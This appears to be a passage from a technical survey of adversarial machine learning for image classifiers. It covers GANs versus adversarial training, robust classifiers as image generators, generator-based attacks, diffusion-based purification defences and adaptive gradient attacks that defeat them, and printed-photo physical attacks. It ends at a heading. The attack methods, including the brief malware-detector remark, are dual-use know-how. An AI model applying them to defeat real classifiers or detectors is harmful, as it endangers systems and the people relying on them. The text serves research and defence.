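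For each pair of networks, the researchers picked two of eight classes, such as lion and race car, and assigned one to each network. They then searched for a picture that each network would confidently put in its assigned class. An image generator, BigGAN, made the pictures, and the search adjusted the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like shapes. Ten people judged each picture.

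Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50%, but one network could have done much better than the others, and none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

Unclear pictures don't explain the networks' low agreement with people. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

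The networks matched people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on pictures designed to make other networks disagree. Among the 17 robust networks not used to make any of the pictures, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

The researchers explain that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around its training images, and gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries between classes should lie farther away. All the networks were trained for or ranked on the same L∞ budget of 4/255, so results might differ for other kinds of robustness.

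## Generative adversarial networks: an adversary that trains a generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that compete during training, so that one of them learns to produce realistic data such as pictures of faces. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, in the same year as FGSM and with the same lead author. The developer controls both networks, so nobody is under attack.

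Training a network to generate pictures requires a way to measure how realistic they are. Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that some fellow students wanted to compare statistics of real and generated pictures, such as average brightness and the products of all pairs and triplets of pixels. But even a 1,000-pixel picture has about 166 million triplets. Goodfellow suggested training a second network to find the features worth checking.

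### The two networks and their game

The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D takes a picture and returns the probability that it came from the real training data. The value function is high when the discriminator does well:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real pictures x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z

Training raises V by changing the discriminator's weights and lowers it by changing the generator's:

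min over G, max over D of V(D, G)

Suppose the discriminator gives every real picture a 90% probability of being real and every generated one 20%. Then V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its pictures are rated 60%, V falls to ln 0.9 + ln 0.4, or about −1.02. A perfect discriminator would bring V up to zero.

The developer alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of real pictures and a batch of random z, and generate a picture from each z.
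2. Move the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises V.
3. Carry out steps 1 and 2 k times in all. (The 2014 experiments used k = 1.)
4. Draw a new batch of z, and move the generator's weights a small step in the direction that lowers V.
5. Return to step 1.

The generator never receives a training picture. In step 4, the developer first computes how V changes with each number in a generated picture, and then how each of those numbers changes with the generator's weights. The first result is the discriminator's input gradient. An FGSM attacker computes the same kind of gradient from a classifier, but uses it to alter one picture, while the GAN developer uses it to alter the weights that produce all the generated pictures.

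Early in training this gradient almost vanishes, because the discriminator confidently rejects the poor generated pictures. If s is the discriminator's score before the last step turns it into a probability, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. At D = 0.01, the slope is only −0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 1 − D, or 0.99. (Carlini and Wagner similarly got around defensive distillation by changing the loss.) With this change to the generator's objective, one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss, so a single value function no longer describes the game.

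### The best possible discriminator

Hold the generator fixed, and let p_data(x) and p_g(x) be the probability densities of picture x in the real and the generated data. The picture x contributes this much to V:

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

A discriminator with no limits could choose D(x) separately for each picture. The contribution is highest where its slope with respect to D(x) is zero:

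p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x))

Solving for D(x) gives the optimal discriminator:

D\*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If the data density is 0.3 and the generator density is 0.1, the discriminator's best output is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The contribution to V is then −0.225, compared with −0.277 for an output of 0.5 and −0.262 for 0.9. The odds of 0.75 to 0.25 equal the ratio of the two densities, 3, so we can also tell from this output that the generator makes this kind of picture a third as often as it should. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, points out that the discriminator can therefore be seen as a teacher rather than an adversary.

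When the two densities are equal everywhere, the best answer is always 0.5 and the value of the game is log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39. To see that no generator can do better against an optimal discriminator, put D\* into V:

max over D of V(D, G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise.

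Suppose the real data consists of two equally common pictures, and the generator makes only the first. The best discriminator gives the first picture 0.5/1.5, or one third, and the second picture 1. The value is ½ ln(1/3) + ½ ln 1 + ln(2/3), or about −0.95. The generator can lower it to −1.39 by making both pictures equally often.

### Why the convergence proof doesn't cover real networks

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this solution under three conditions. Both networks must have enough capacity to represent any function the game requires. The discriminator must reach its optimum after every change to the generator. Each update must change the density p_g itself, in small enough steps, to lower the value against that optimal discriminator. For any fixed D, V is linear in p_g, so the maximum of V over D is a convex function of p_g, and small downhill steps can't get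 stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

Real training breaks all three conditions. A network of a given size can represent only some distributions. The discriminator gets only one or a few steps at a time, because training it to its optimum every time would take too long and make it overfit the training pictures. The developer also changes the generator's weights, not the density directly. The density depends on the weights in a complicated way, so V is no longer convex in the weights.

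In the reviews posted by NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Generative Adversarial Nets*, one reviewer objected that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". Goodfellow and colleagues replied that they had meant to show that the criterion is sensible. In the published version, they state that "the proofs do not apply" in practice, words that don't appear in the preprint. The proof establishes that the game has the right solution, but not that training will find it.

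Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates the problem with the game V = xy, in which one player chooses x to lower V and the other chooses y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players start at (1, 0) and both take steps of 0.1 times the slope, they move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). They keep circling the solution and drifting outwards, and after 100 steps their distance from it has grown from 1 to about 1.64. Even with infinitely small steps, they would circle forever at the same distance.

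GANs often similarly switch from one kind of picture to another without settling. A common form of this is mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of picture, such as several views of the same dog. Goodfellow suggests that the order of the min and the max may be responsible. In the problem above, the generator is trained against a discriminator that has already adapted to it. If the order is reversed, the generator is trained against a fixed discriminator, and it does best by producing only the picture that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that picture, and the generator moves on to another. Training in small alternating steps doesn't clearly follow either order.

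The need to train a second network inside the training of the first is also much of the reason that GANs are no longer the state of the art, according to Goodfellow's 2025 interview with Bauman. Later methods produce better images without this nested training. But many image generators are still trained partly with a GAN loss, which rewards outputs that a discriminator classifies as real.

### The two min-max problems compared

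Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues define it, also has an outer minimization over the classifier's weights and an inner maximization over the perturbations.

| | GAN training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Player that minimises | Generator | Classifier |
| Adversary, which maximises | Discriminator, a second network | An attack such as PGD |
| What the adversary chooses | One set of network weights, used for every picture | One perturbation for each picture |
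| What limits the adversary | The network's design and the training steps it gets | The perturbation budget ε and the number of attack steps |
| What the adversary keeps from one round to the next | Its weights | Nothing |
| What the developer keeps afterwards | Usually the generator | The classifier |
| Success | Generated data matches real data, and the discriminator can only guess | The loss stays low under the worst permitted change |

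(Some developers keep the discriminator instead. Goodfellow's tutorial describes classifiers for data with few labels, in which the discriminator sorts pictures into the n real classes plus one class for fakes.)

The table matches the players by their place in the formulas, following the GAN paper, which calls the discriminator the adversary. They can also be matched by who fools whom. The generator then corresponds to the attacker, since it makes inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and the discriminator corresponds to the classifier under attack. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) make this second comparison in their survey *Security Matters*. They write that the goal of adversarial learning is a classifier that withstands the strongest generator of attacks, while the goal of a GAN is a generator that the strongest discriminator can't catch. Much of the confusion probably comes from mixing the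 two comparisons, because the classifier is the adversary in one formula and faces the adversary in the other.

GAN training and adversarial training are mathematically alike in one important respect. In both, the developer finds the adversary's best move, holds it fixed, and computes the other player's gradient at that point. Danskin's theorem justifies this for adversarial training, and the GAN convergence proof uses a closely related rule for the maximum of convex functions. In practice, both methods stop the search for the best move early, and both can fail if the adversary is too weak. Classifiers trained on FGSM examples can fail completely against PGD, and a generator updated too many times against an outdated discriminator can collapse to producing only a few images.

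Training the discriminator also resembles adversarial training, because the discriminator learns from inputs made to fool its current version, correctly labeled "fake". A trick for one problem might therefore help with the other. In his tutorial, Goodfellow recommends training the discriminator to give real pictures a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. He notes that a similar softening of the labels makes ordinary classifiers less vulnerable to adversarial examples, and expects it to help the discriminator resist the generator.

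But the two adversaries solve different kinds of problem. With 50,000 training pictures, the inner maximization in adversarial training consists of 50,000 separate searches, each confined to a small region around one picture. The discriminator uses the same weights for all pictures, and a generated picture has no original it must stay close to. A GAN has no ε, so its training gives no guarantee about small changes to a picture. Adversarial training also has no fixed target like the GAN's −log 4, because the lowest achievable loss depends on the data, the network and the budget.

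Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that attackers often have goals of their own, such as causing one particular wrong answer, which differ from maximising the defender's losses. A shared min-max formula therefore isn't what makes a situation adversarial.

### How "adversarial training" came to have two meanings

GANs and adversarial examples share the word "adversarial" in large part because of Goodfellow. He says in the 2018 lecture that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and he then led the work on both GANs and FGSM.

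The published version of "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) says, in a passage missing from the preprint, that GANs have been "sometimes confused" with adversarial examples. It explains that researchers use adversarial examples mainly to study how networks behave, not to train a generative model. It adds that adversarial examples suggest GAN training could be inefficient. If a classifier can confidently recognise a class in a picture with none of that class's visible features, a generator might get pictures past its discriminator without making them realistic.

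In December 2016, NIPS held a workshop called "Adversarial Training". The official NIPS page, *Adversarial Training*, defines the term as machines learning together by pursuing competing goals, and gives GANs as its example. It lists seven topics, one of which is attacks and regularisation based on adversarial perturbations. According to an invited speaker's account, *NIPS 2016 Generative Adversarial Training workshop talk* (2016), most of the content was about GANs.

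In *Introduction to Generative Adversarial Networks*, his slides for the same workshop, Goodfellow (2016) called adversarial training "a phrase whose usage is in flux". He used it to mean training a model on worst-case inputs that an adversary chooses. This covered a 1959 checkers program that played against a copy of itself, robust optimisation, and training on adversarial examples. He included GANs because one network produces the worst-case input for the other. That describes the discriminator well, but the generator's input is random noise, which no adversary chooses. Later in the talk he also applied the phrase to people, with markets and deliberate practice as examples.

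Goodfellow (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, again grouped board games, GANs and spam filters together because all of them involve finding an equilibrium rather than a minimum. The grouping is mathematically reasonable, but it ignores whether the adversary is part of the training method or someone who wants the model to fail, which is the difference that matters most for security.

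The term "adversarial training" still has both meanings. Robustness researchers mostly use it for the method of Mądry and colleagues, while Goodfellow, in the 2025 interview, uses it for GAN losses in image generators.

The confusion with adversarial examples also appears in at least one textbook. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), in a version dated October 2026, says that "GANs are generative models that generate adversarial examples", and that the generator misleads the discriminator to make better discriminators. It presents this as a way to make image recognisers more robust, with realistic pictures as another use. Its preface is from April 2020 and Springer first published the book that November, so the passage may be years old and isn't good evidence of how textbooks written in 2026 treat the subject.

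The first claim is defensible under a loose definition of adversarial examples. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow counted any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as a real picture. A generated picture that the discriminator classifies as real could qualify if we treat the generator as the attacker. But the claim misrepresents the purpose of a GAN, since the developer usually wants the pictures and discards the discriminator. A discriminator trained to distinguish real faces from generated ones also doesn't protect a separate classifier against small perturbations.

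### Predictability minimisation and the priority dispute

The idea of setting two networks against each other is older than GANs. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed predictability minimisation, in which an encoder network turns each input into several numbers, called a code. A second network learns to predict each number from the others, while the encoder learns to make these predictions fail. If prediction becomes impossible, the numbers are statistically independent, so none repeats information in the others.

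Suppose two of the numbers record the brightness of the left and right halves of a photograph. Each is usually a good predictor of the other. The encoder might do better by recording the overall brightness and the difference between the halves.

A reviewer of the GAN paper asked whether the new method should be called "inverse PM". Predictability minimisation turns complicated data into independent numbers, while a GAN turns independent random numbers into complicated data. The preprint hadn't mentioned the older method, but the published version calls it the most relevant earlier work with competing networks and gives three differences:

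- In a GAN, the competition is the only training criterion. In predictability minimisation, it is an extra term that encourages independence while the network does some other task.
- Predictability minimisation compares two single numbers, one from each network. In a GAN, the whole output of one network, such as a picture, is the input of the other.
- A GAN is a minimax game, while predictability minimisation is an ordinary optimisation problem with one function to minimise.

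Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, rejects the third point because the encoder maximises the same function that the predictor minimises. He also argues that GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity, a method he published in 1990 in which one network chooses actions and another predicts their effects. The first network's reward is the second one's error, so it learns to choose actions whose effects the second can't yet predict.

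Schmidhuber gets a GAN from this by limiting each trial to a single action, outputting a picture. The environment returns 1 if the picture belongs to a given training set and 0 otherwise. Real pictures from that set replace a fixed share of the outputs. The second network, which predicts the 1 or 0, is the discriminator. He also points to a 2010 proposal, now called a conditional GAN, whose generator takes varied inputs from the environment instead of random noise.

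As Schmidhuber describes it, predictability minimisation is clearly a minimax game, and the published GAN paper was wrong to say otherwise. The other two differences the paper lists don't depend on that point. GANs can also be derived from artificial curiosity, but only by adding the training set and the fixed share of real pictures, which make the generator learn to imitate data. It seems fair to credit the work of 1990 and 1991 with the general principle of two networks that push one objective in opposite directions, and the 2014 paper with the proof that the solution of the GAN game is the data distribution.

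Public descriptions still differ on who gets credit for GANs. A biography on the European Commission's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* page credits him with introducing their principles in 1990 and 1991, while Bauman calls Goodfellow their inventor.

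## Robust classifiers that generate images, and generators used in attack and defence

An adversarially trained classifier can generate images as well as label them. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated images without a generator network by running a targeted attack on one such classifier. Their aim was to create images rather than to make the classifier fail.

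### Drawing with a targeted attack

For ImageNet, the procedure was:

1. Train a classifier on PGD examples with an L2 budget of 3.
2. For the chosen class, measure the average picture and how its pixel values vary together. Draw a random starting picture from a normal distribution with the same statistics.
3. Run targeted PGD from there for 60 steps, raising the probability of the chosen class and staying within an L2 distance of 40.

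A distance of 40 is about 13 times the budget used in training. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, it changes each colour value by about 26 out of 255, which is easy to see.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their results with those of two GANs using two standard scores. The Inception Score is high if a separate classifier labels each generated picture confidently and the labels vary across pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the inner-layer values that a network computes for generated and real pictures, and a lower distance is better.

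| Test | Real pictures | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception Score | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet, Inception Score | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |
| ImageNet, FID | | 7.4 | | 36.0 |

The ImageNet win on Inception Score is misleading. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the generated images are adversarial examples, which transfer between classifiers, so they tend to make the scoring classifier confident and raise the score. FID is harder to improve this way, and BigGAN's FID was far better. Still, the result is striking for a network that was not trained to generate images and was only 45% accurate as a classifier.

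The same procedure on an ordinary classifier produces something like noise. Such a classifier responds strongly to non-robust features, so the search finds those first and raises the classifier's confidence to near-certainty while hardly changing the picture. An adversarially trained network barely responds to them, so the search has to add large features such as stripes or a face.

A classifier can generate only the features it has learned to use for classification. Santurkar and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from zebras with an L∞ perturbation budget, and it seemed to associate horses with blue sky. It failed to turn images of zebras into horses. A network trained with an L2 budget did much better.

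### Classifiers as energy functions

Another explanation starts from the fact that ordinary training doesn't determine the overall level of a classifier's logits. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. With two classes, logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first class a probability of 88%.

Joint energy-based models (JEMs), which date from 2019, use this spare freedom to represent how likely a picture is. If z₁, …, z_K are the logits for a picture x, then

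density of x = (exp z₁ + … + exp z_K) / Z

energy of x = −log(exp z₁ + … + exp z_K)

Pictures with lower energy are more likely. Z is a sum over every possible picture, which has far too many terms to compute, but it isn't needed to compare two pictures. In the example, the energies are −2.13 and −12.13, so under the model the second picture is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the first.

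To fit such a model, a developer raises the logits of real pictures with their correct labels and lowers the logits of pictures sampled from the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* *of Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial examples can stand in for those samples. Let x be a real picture with label y, and x̂ a sample that the network labels ŷ. The quantity to raise is

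z_y(x) − z_ŷ(x̂) = [z_y(x) − z_y(x̂)] + [z_y(x̂) − z_ŷ(x̂)]

The second bracket, averaged over the network's own predictions for x̂, has the same gradient as the log-probability of y at x̂. Raising it is therefore the same as training on x̂ with the correct label, as adversarial training does. The first bracket brings the logits of the two pictures closer together. PGD training leaves it out, while TRADES has a term with a similar effect.

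If the developer replaces x̂ with the real picture x, the first bracket disappears and the second becomes ordinary training. In this account, an ordinary classifier can't generate images because it trains only on real pictures.

PGD also resembles a method for drawing samples. Each PGD step raises the model's density and lowers the logit of the correct class, whereas a proper sampler would only raise the density and add random noise.

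The argument is suggestive but incomplete. The bracket that PGD training keeps doesn't change when all the logits for x̂ rise by the same amount, so only the omitted bracket determines how likely one picture is compared with another. PGD examples also stay close to real pictures, while a sample from the model could be anywhere in image space.

The account suggests a better way to generate images. A targeted attack raises the chosen logit but also lowers the density. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried removing the drop in density and then reversing it, using the CIFAR-10 classifier from 2019. The Inception Score rose from 9.26 to 9.77 and then 9.80, and FID improved from 56.72 to 55.91. These are small gains. Rerunning the original attack with their settings had already raised the Inception Score to 9.26, from the 7.5 that Santurkar and colleagues had reported. DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020,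 has a similar Inception Score of 9.46 but a much better FID of 3.17.

### Closing the energy gap

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured how much the energy of a CIFAR-10 picture changes when an attacker perturbs it:

| Training | Mean energy gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM, a later JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
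| PGD training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |

Models with smaller gaps were more robust, but the gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten would make the gap about ten times larger without changing any answer, so the table alone doesn't show that a small gap causes robustness.

Jiang and colleagues built a training method, EB-JDAT, to close the gap directly. It combines three terms. One trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Another is a min-max problem of its own, in which the attack looks for a perturbation that raises the energy and training then brings the energy back down. The third is the JEM term, which trains the model to generate pictures. They tested the contribution of each on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

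| Terms used | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| With the energy-gap term | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| With the generation term as well | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

The generation term slightly improved the pictures and clean accuracy, but not robustness. The robustness and most of the improvement in the pictures came from the adversary. The first version was also unstable, and its training collapsed at the 41st pass through the data.

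A version built on SADAJEM reached 90.39% clean accuracy, 66.30% accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42. The best of the nine published adversarial training methods in the comparison reached 55.52% under AutoAttack. The version without the energy terms already reached 62.96%, so most of the lead does not come from them. Jiang and colleagues designed no attack specifically for their defence, so 66.30% may be too high. The best JEM they compared generated better images, with an FID of 17.38, and reached 96.03% clean accuracy, but only 29.63% under AutoAttack.

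### Training a generator, a discriminator and an attacker together

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) combined GAN training and adversarial training in one loop. The generator makes fake images, a PGD attacker perturbs the real ones, and the discriminator has to tell real from fake and name the class of each real image. Liu and Hsieh then trained the discriminator further as an ordinary classifier, on adversarial versions of both real and generated images.

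Training a generator and a robust discriminator together could help both. An adversarially trained classifier is much more robust around its training images than around new ones, so a generator could help by supplying more images for adversarial training. A robust discriminator could help the generator in turn. If a tiny change to an image can fool the discriminator, the generator can fool it by changing its own weights very little, and so learns slowly. A robust discriminator forces the generator to make larger improvements.

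On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong PGD attack rose from 29.6% with adversarial training alone to 36.4%. On images from 143 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, clean accuracy rose from 20.05% to 32.4%, and accuracy under attack with an L∞ budget of about 4/255 rose from 8.32% to 13.7%. The generator also reached a given quality three to seven times faster when training included the attacker, and its Inception Score was higher than that of SN-GAN, a leading GAN of the time.

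The robustness figures were measured only with PGD, so they are probably somewhat high, but the comparison with adversarial training used the same network and attack. The generator helped the classifier by modelling the data. The attacker supplied adversarial examples and helped the generator by making the discriminator harder to fool.

Generators can also find adversarial examples by accident. In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) found that several GANs commonly had pairs of almost identical pictures from the same generator where the discriminator accepted one and rejected the other. This supports the concern in the published 2014 GAN paper that a generator might learn to fool its discriminator without producing more realistic pictures.

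Their remedy is to perturb both real and generated pictures by one gradient step before each update of the discriminator. If h(x) is the discriminator's objective for a real picture, a step of −ε∇h(x) gives

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) − ε‖∇h(x)‖²

Training on the perturbed picture therefore penalises steep slopes, which a generator could exploit. FID improved by 11.5% on CIFAR-100 and 13.2% on a set of bedroom photographs.

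### Generators that attack

PGD computes new gradients for every image. An attacker can instead train a network to output the perturbation. Once trained, the network produces each perturbation in a single pass, without knowledge of the target's weights.

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, trained such a generator G alongside the classifier it attacks:

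min over the classifier, max over G of the total of [ loss(x, y) + λ loss(x + εG(x), y) ]

The last layer of G keeps its outputs between −1 and 1, so the perturbation stays within the L∞ budget ε. This is adversarial training with a GAN-like adversary, except that G, unlike a GAN's generator, doesn't have to learn what real images look like.

The generator is a more limited adversary than PGD because it can't optimize the perturbation for each picture separately. Wang and Yu found that the classifier tended to become too strong for the generator, so they gave the generator five training steps on each batch for each classifier step. They argue that their method suits defending against black-box attackers, who, like the generator, have no access to the classifier's weights. They report results on par with PGD training against black-box attacks, a weaker claim than white-box robustness.

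AdvGAN, a method from 2018, trains a generator to alter images so that they fool a fixed classifier. It uses a discriminator only to keep the altered images realistic, by checking whether they still look like originals.

In their survey of GANs in privacy and security, *Generative Adversarial Networks*, Cai, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe methods that use the generator as either attacker or defender. Their claim that GANs remove the need to assume in advance what an opponent can do is too strong, because the generator's design, its training and any budget are all assumptions about the opponent.

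An attacker could train a generator on a malware detector's verdicts to learn which features to add to a malicious file, but would still need to produce a working file with those features.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* describes attacks in which a diffusion model generates a whole picture from scratch while the attacker steers each stage towards a wrong answer. The attack needs the diffusion model to make the picture convincing and the steering to make it adversarial. Because there is no original picture, there is no perturbation limit ε, and the only limit is that people should still see the intended object.

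### Cleaning the picture before classifying it

Defenders can use a generator to remove a perturbation before the classifier sees the picture. Defense-GAN searches for the generator input z whose output is closest to the picture x:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² over z

Defense-GAN then classifies the generator's output G(z) instead of the input x. This is meant to remove adversarial perturbations, which a GAN trained on ordinary pictures should be unable to reproduce. But if some of the generator's outputs fool the classifier, the cleaning step leaves them unchanged. An adapted attack by Athalye and colleagues partly succeeded against the defence.

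*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a more powerful version, DiffPure, which adds random noise to the picture to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a related purifier, found that adding more noise steadily raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

DiffPure's developers reported up to 5.44 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points more on ImageNet. They tried to test it properly by attacking the purifier and classifier together, which requires a gradient through every denoising step. Because computing this gradient directly takes a great deal of memory, they used the adjoint method, which finds it by solving a second equation.

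*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead computed the gradient directly through the steps and averaged it over many random draws. An attacker with full knowledge and an L∞ budget of 8/255 then reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%, 27.54 points below the reported figure. AutoAttack was less effective than this attack, so it was a poor test of a randomised defence.

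*DiffAttack* (2023) strengthened the attack further by trying to disrupt the cleaning itself as well as change the final answer. *FlowPure* (2025) introduces one of the newer purifiers, but reports that attacks with exact gradients reduced robust accuracy to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on CIFAR-100. It concludes that none of the methods it tested, including its own, is practical against such an attacker.

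The remaining protection seems to come mostly from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) compared random and deterministic versions of the denoising and concluded that purifiers don't remove perturbations effectively, and resist attacks mainly because the attacker can't predict the random draws. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) agrees in part, finding that purification rarely restores the original picture and mostly makes the perturbation smoother and more uniform. So the model of the data helps much less than the idea of "cleaning" suggests.

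Later claims of progress depend heavily on the attack used to test them. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39.16% for the previous best purifier. The test used BPDA, an attack that left the purifier out when computing the gradient. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this shortcut works well against JPEG compression or blurring, which hardly alter a clean picture, but poorly against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean pictures considerably. The 69.08% therefore can't be compared with DiffPure's 46.84%, which was measured with direct gradients.

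*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents blocked gradients as an advantage. It adds a blurring step that deliberately stops gradients from passing back through it, and reports much higher white-box accuracy as a result. But a white-box attacker can rewrite that step to let gradients through. Athalye and colleagues had already described the mistake of relying on blocked gradients in 2018.

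### Generated pictures as training data

Generators have helped defenders most by supplying extra images for adversarial training. Rob-GAN used a GAN for this in 2018, and diffusion models later worked much better.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used EDM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They generated five million pictures, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. They then trained with standard TRADES on batches that were 30% real and 70% generated. For larger sets, they kept every generated picture and made each batch 80% generated.

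The gains are large. The ImageNet row comes from Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, and each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Test | No generated pictures | With generated pictures | Number generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 85.29% / 57.14% | 93.25% / 70.69% | 50 million |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 60.86% / 30.03% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 50 million |
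| House numbers (SVHN), L∞ 8/255 | 92.87% / 56.83% | 95.56% / 64.01% | 50 million |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 71.91% / 49.40% | 74.40% / 54.34% | 4 million |

In the first three rows, the networks trained without generated pictures came from other teams and had fewer training passes, so the pictures don't account for the whole difference. But longer training alone wouldn't have removed the difference, because without extra data it leads to robust overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues report that the generated pictures eliminated this problem.

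Earlier work had generated training pictures with DDPM, whose pictures look the same to people as EDM's but have a worse FID. With the same classifier design, a million generated pictures and equally long training, switching from DDPM to EDM raised clean accuracy from 87.33% to 91.43% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 63.96%. The labels may explain part of this gain, because EDM made each picture for a chosen class, while the earlier generator made pictures without labels and a classifier had to add them.

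Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data helps. Generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and a network trained on them needs slightly fewer dimensions to separate the classes. This evidence is weak compared with the direct comparison of two generators, though both explanations could be partly right.

Their own method uses what the diffusion model has learned as well as the pictures it makes. While the classifier trains on an adversarial example, an extra loss term pulls its inner-layer values towards those the diffusion model computes for the original picture. On CIFAR-10 without generated pictures, this raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. On ImageNet, adding it to the network in the table raised clean accuracy to 76.30% and robust accuracy to 56.42%.

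Huang and colleagues also tested whether any network trained on noisy pictures would help as much as the diffusion model. With a million generated pictures, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.35% without the extra term and 64.09% with it. When they replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy pictures, robust accuracy was 62.62%, which suggests that learning to generate pictures matters.

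In all of these experiments, the generator helps because it models the data and so can produce more training images. PGD is still used to perturb them. The number of generated images used has grown quickly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

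## Altered road signs and commercial cars

In the attacks on image classifiers described so far, the attacker could change pixel values directly. Someone who alters a road sign can't, because the car's camera takes the pictures, at distances, angles and light levels the attacker doesn't control. The attacker wants the car to miss the sign or mistake it for another, and can change the sign's surface but not the scene behind it. Researchers usually assume the attacker has white-box access to the network, and they allow changes that people can see.

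### Photographs of printed pictures

The first systematic physical test used printed photographs instead of road signs. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs to fool a standard classifier, Inception v3, but did nothing to help the changes survive printing and rephotographing. They printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight on, and fed the photos to the classifier.

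They compared FGSM with two many-step attacks. One is essentially PGD without the random start, and the other is targeted at whichever class the network considers least likely. These are the accuracies with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack:

| Attack | Altered picture, as a file | Altered picture, photographed | Unaltered picture, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
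| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many-step | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many-step, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The most effective attack on digital image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks produce subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. In simulations, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM examples, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the many-step examples.

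An attacker might try to fool the network more often by printing only images that it misclassifies with at least 80% confidence before printing. This lowered accuracy on the photos to 5.1% for FGSM but raised it to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. The confident mistakes from the least-likely-class attack seem to have depended on exact pixel values that the printer and camera didn't preserve.

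### The objection from a moving camera

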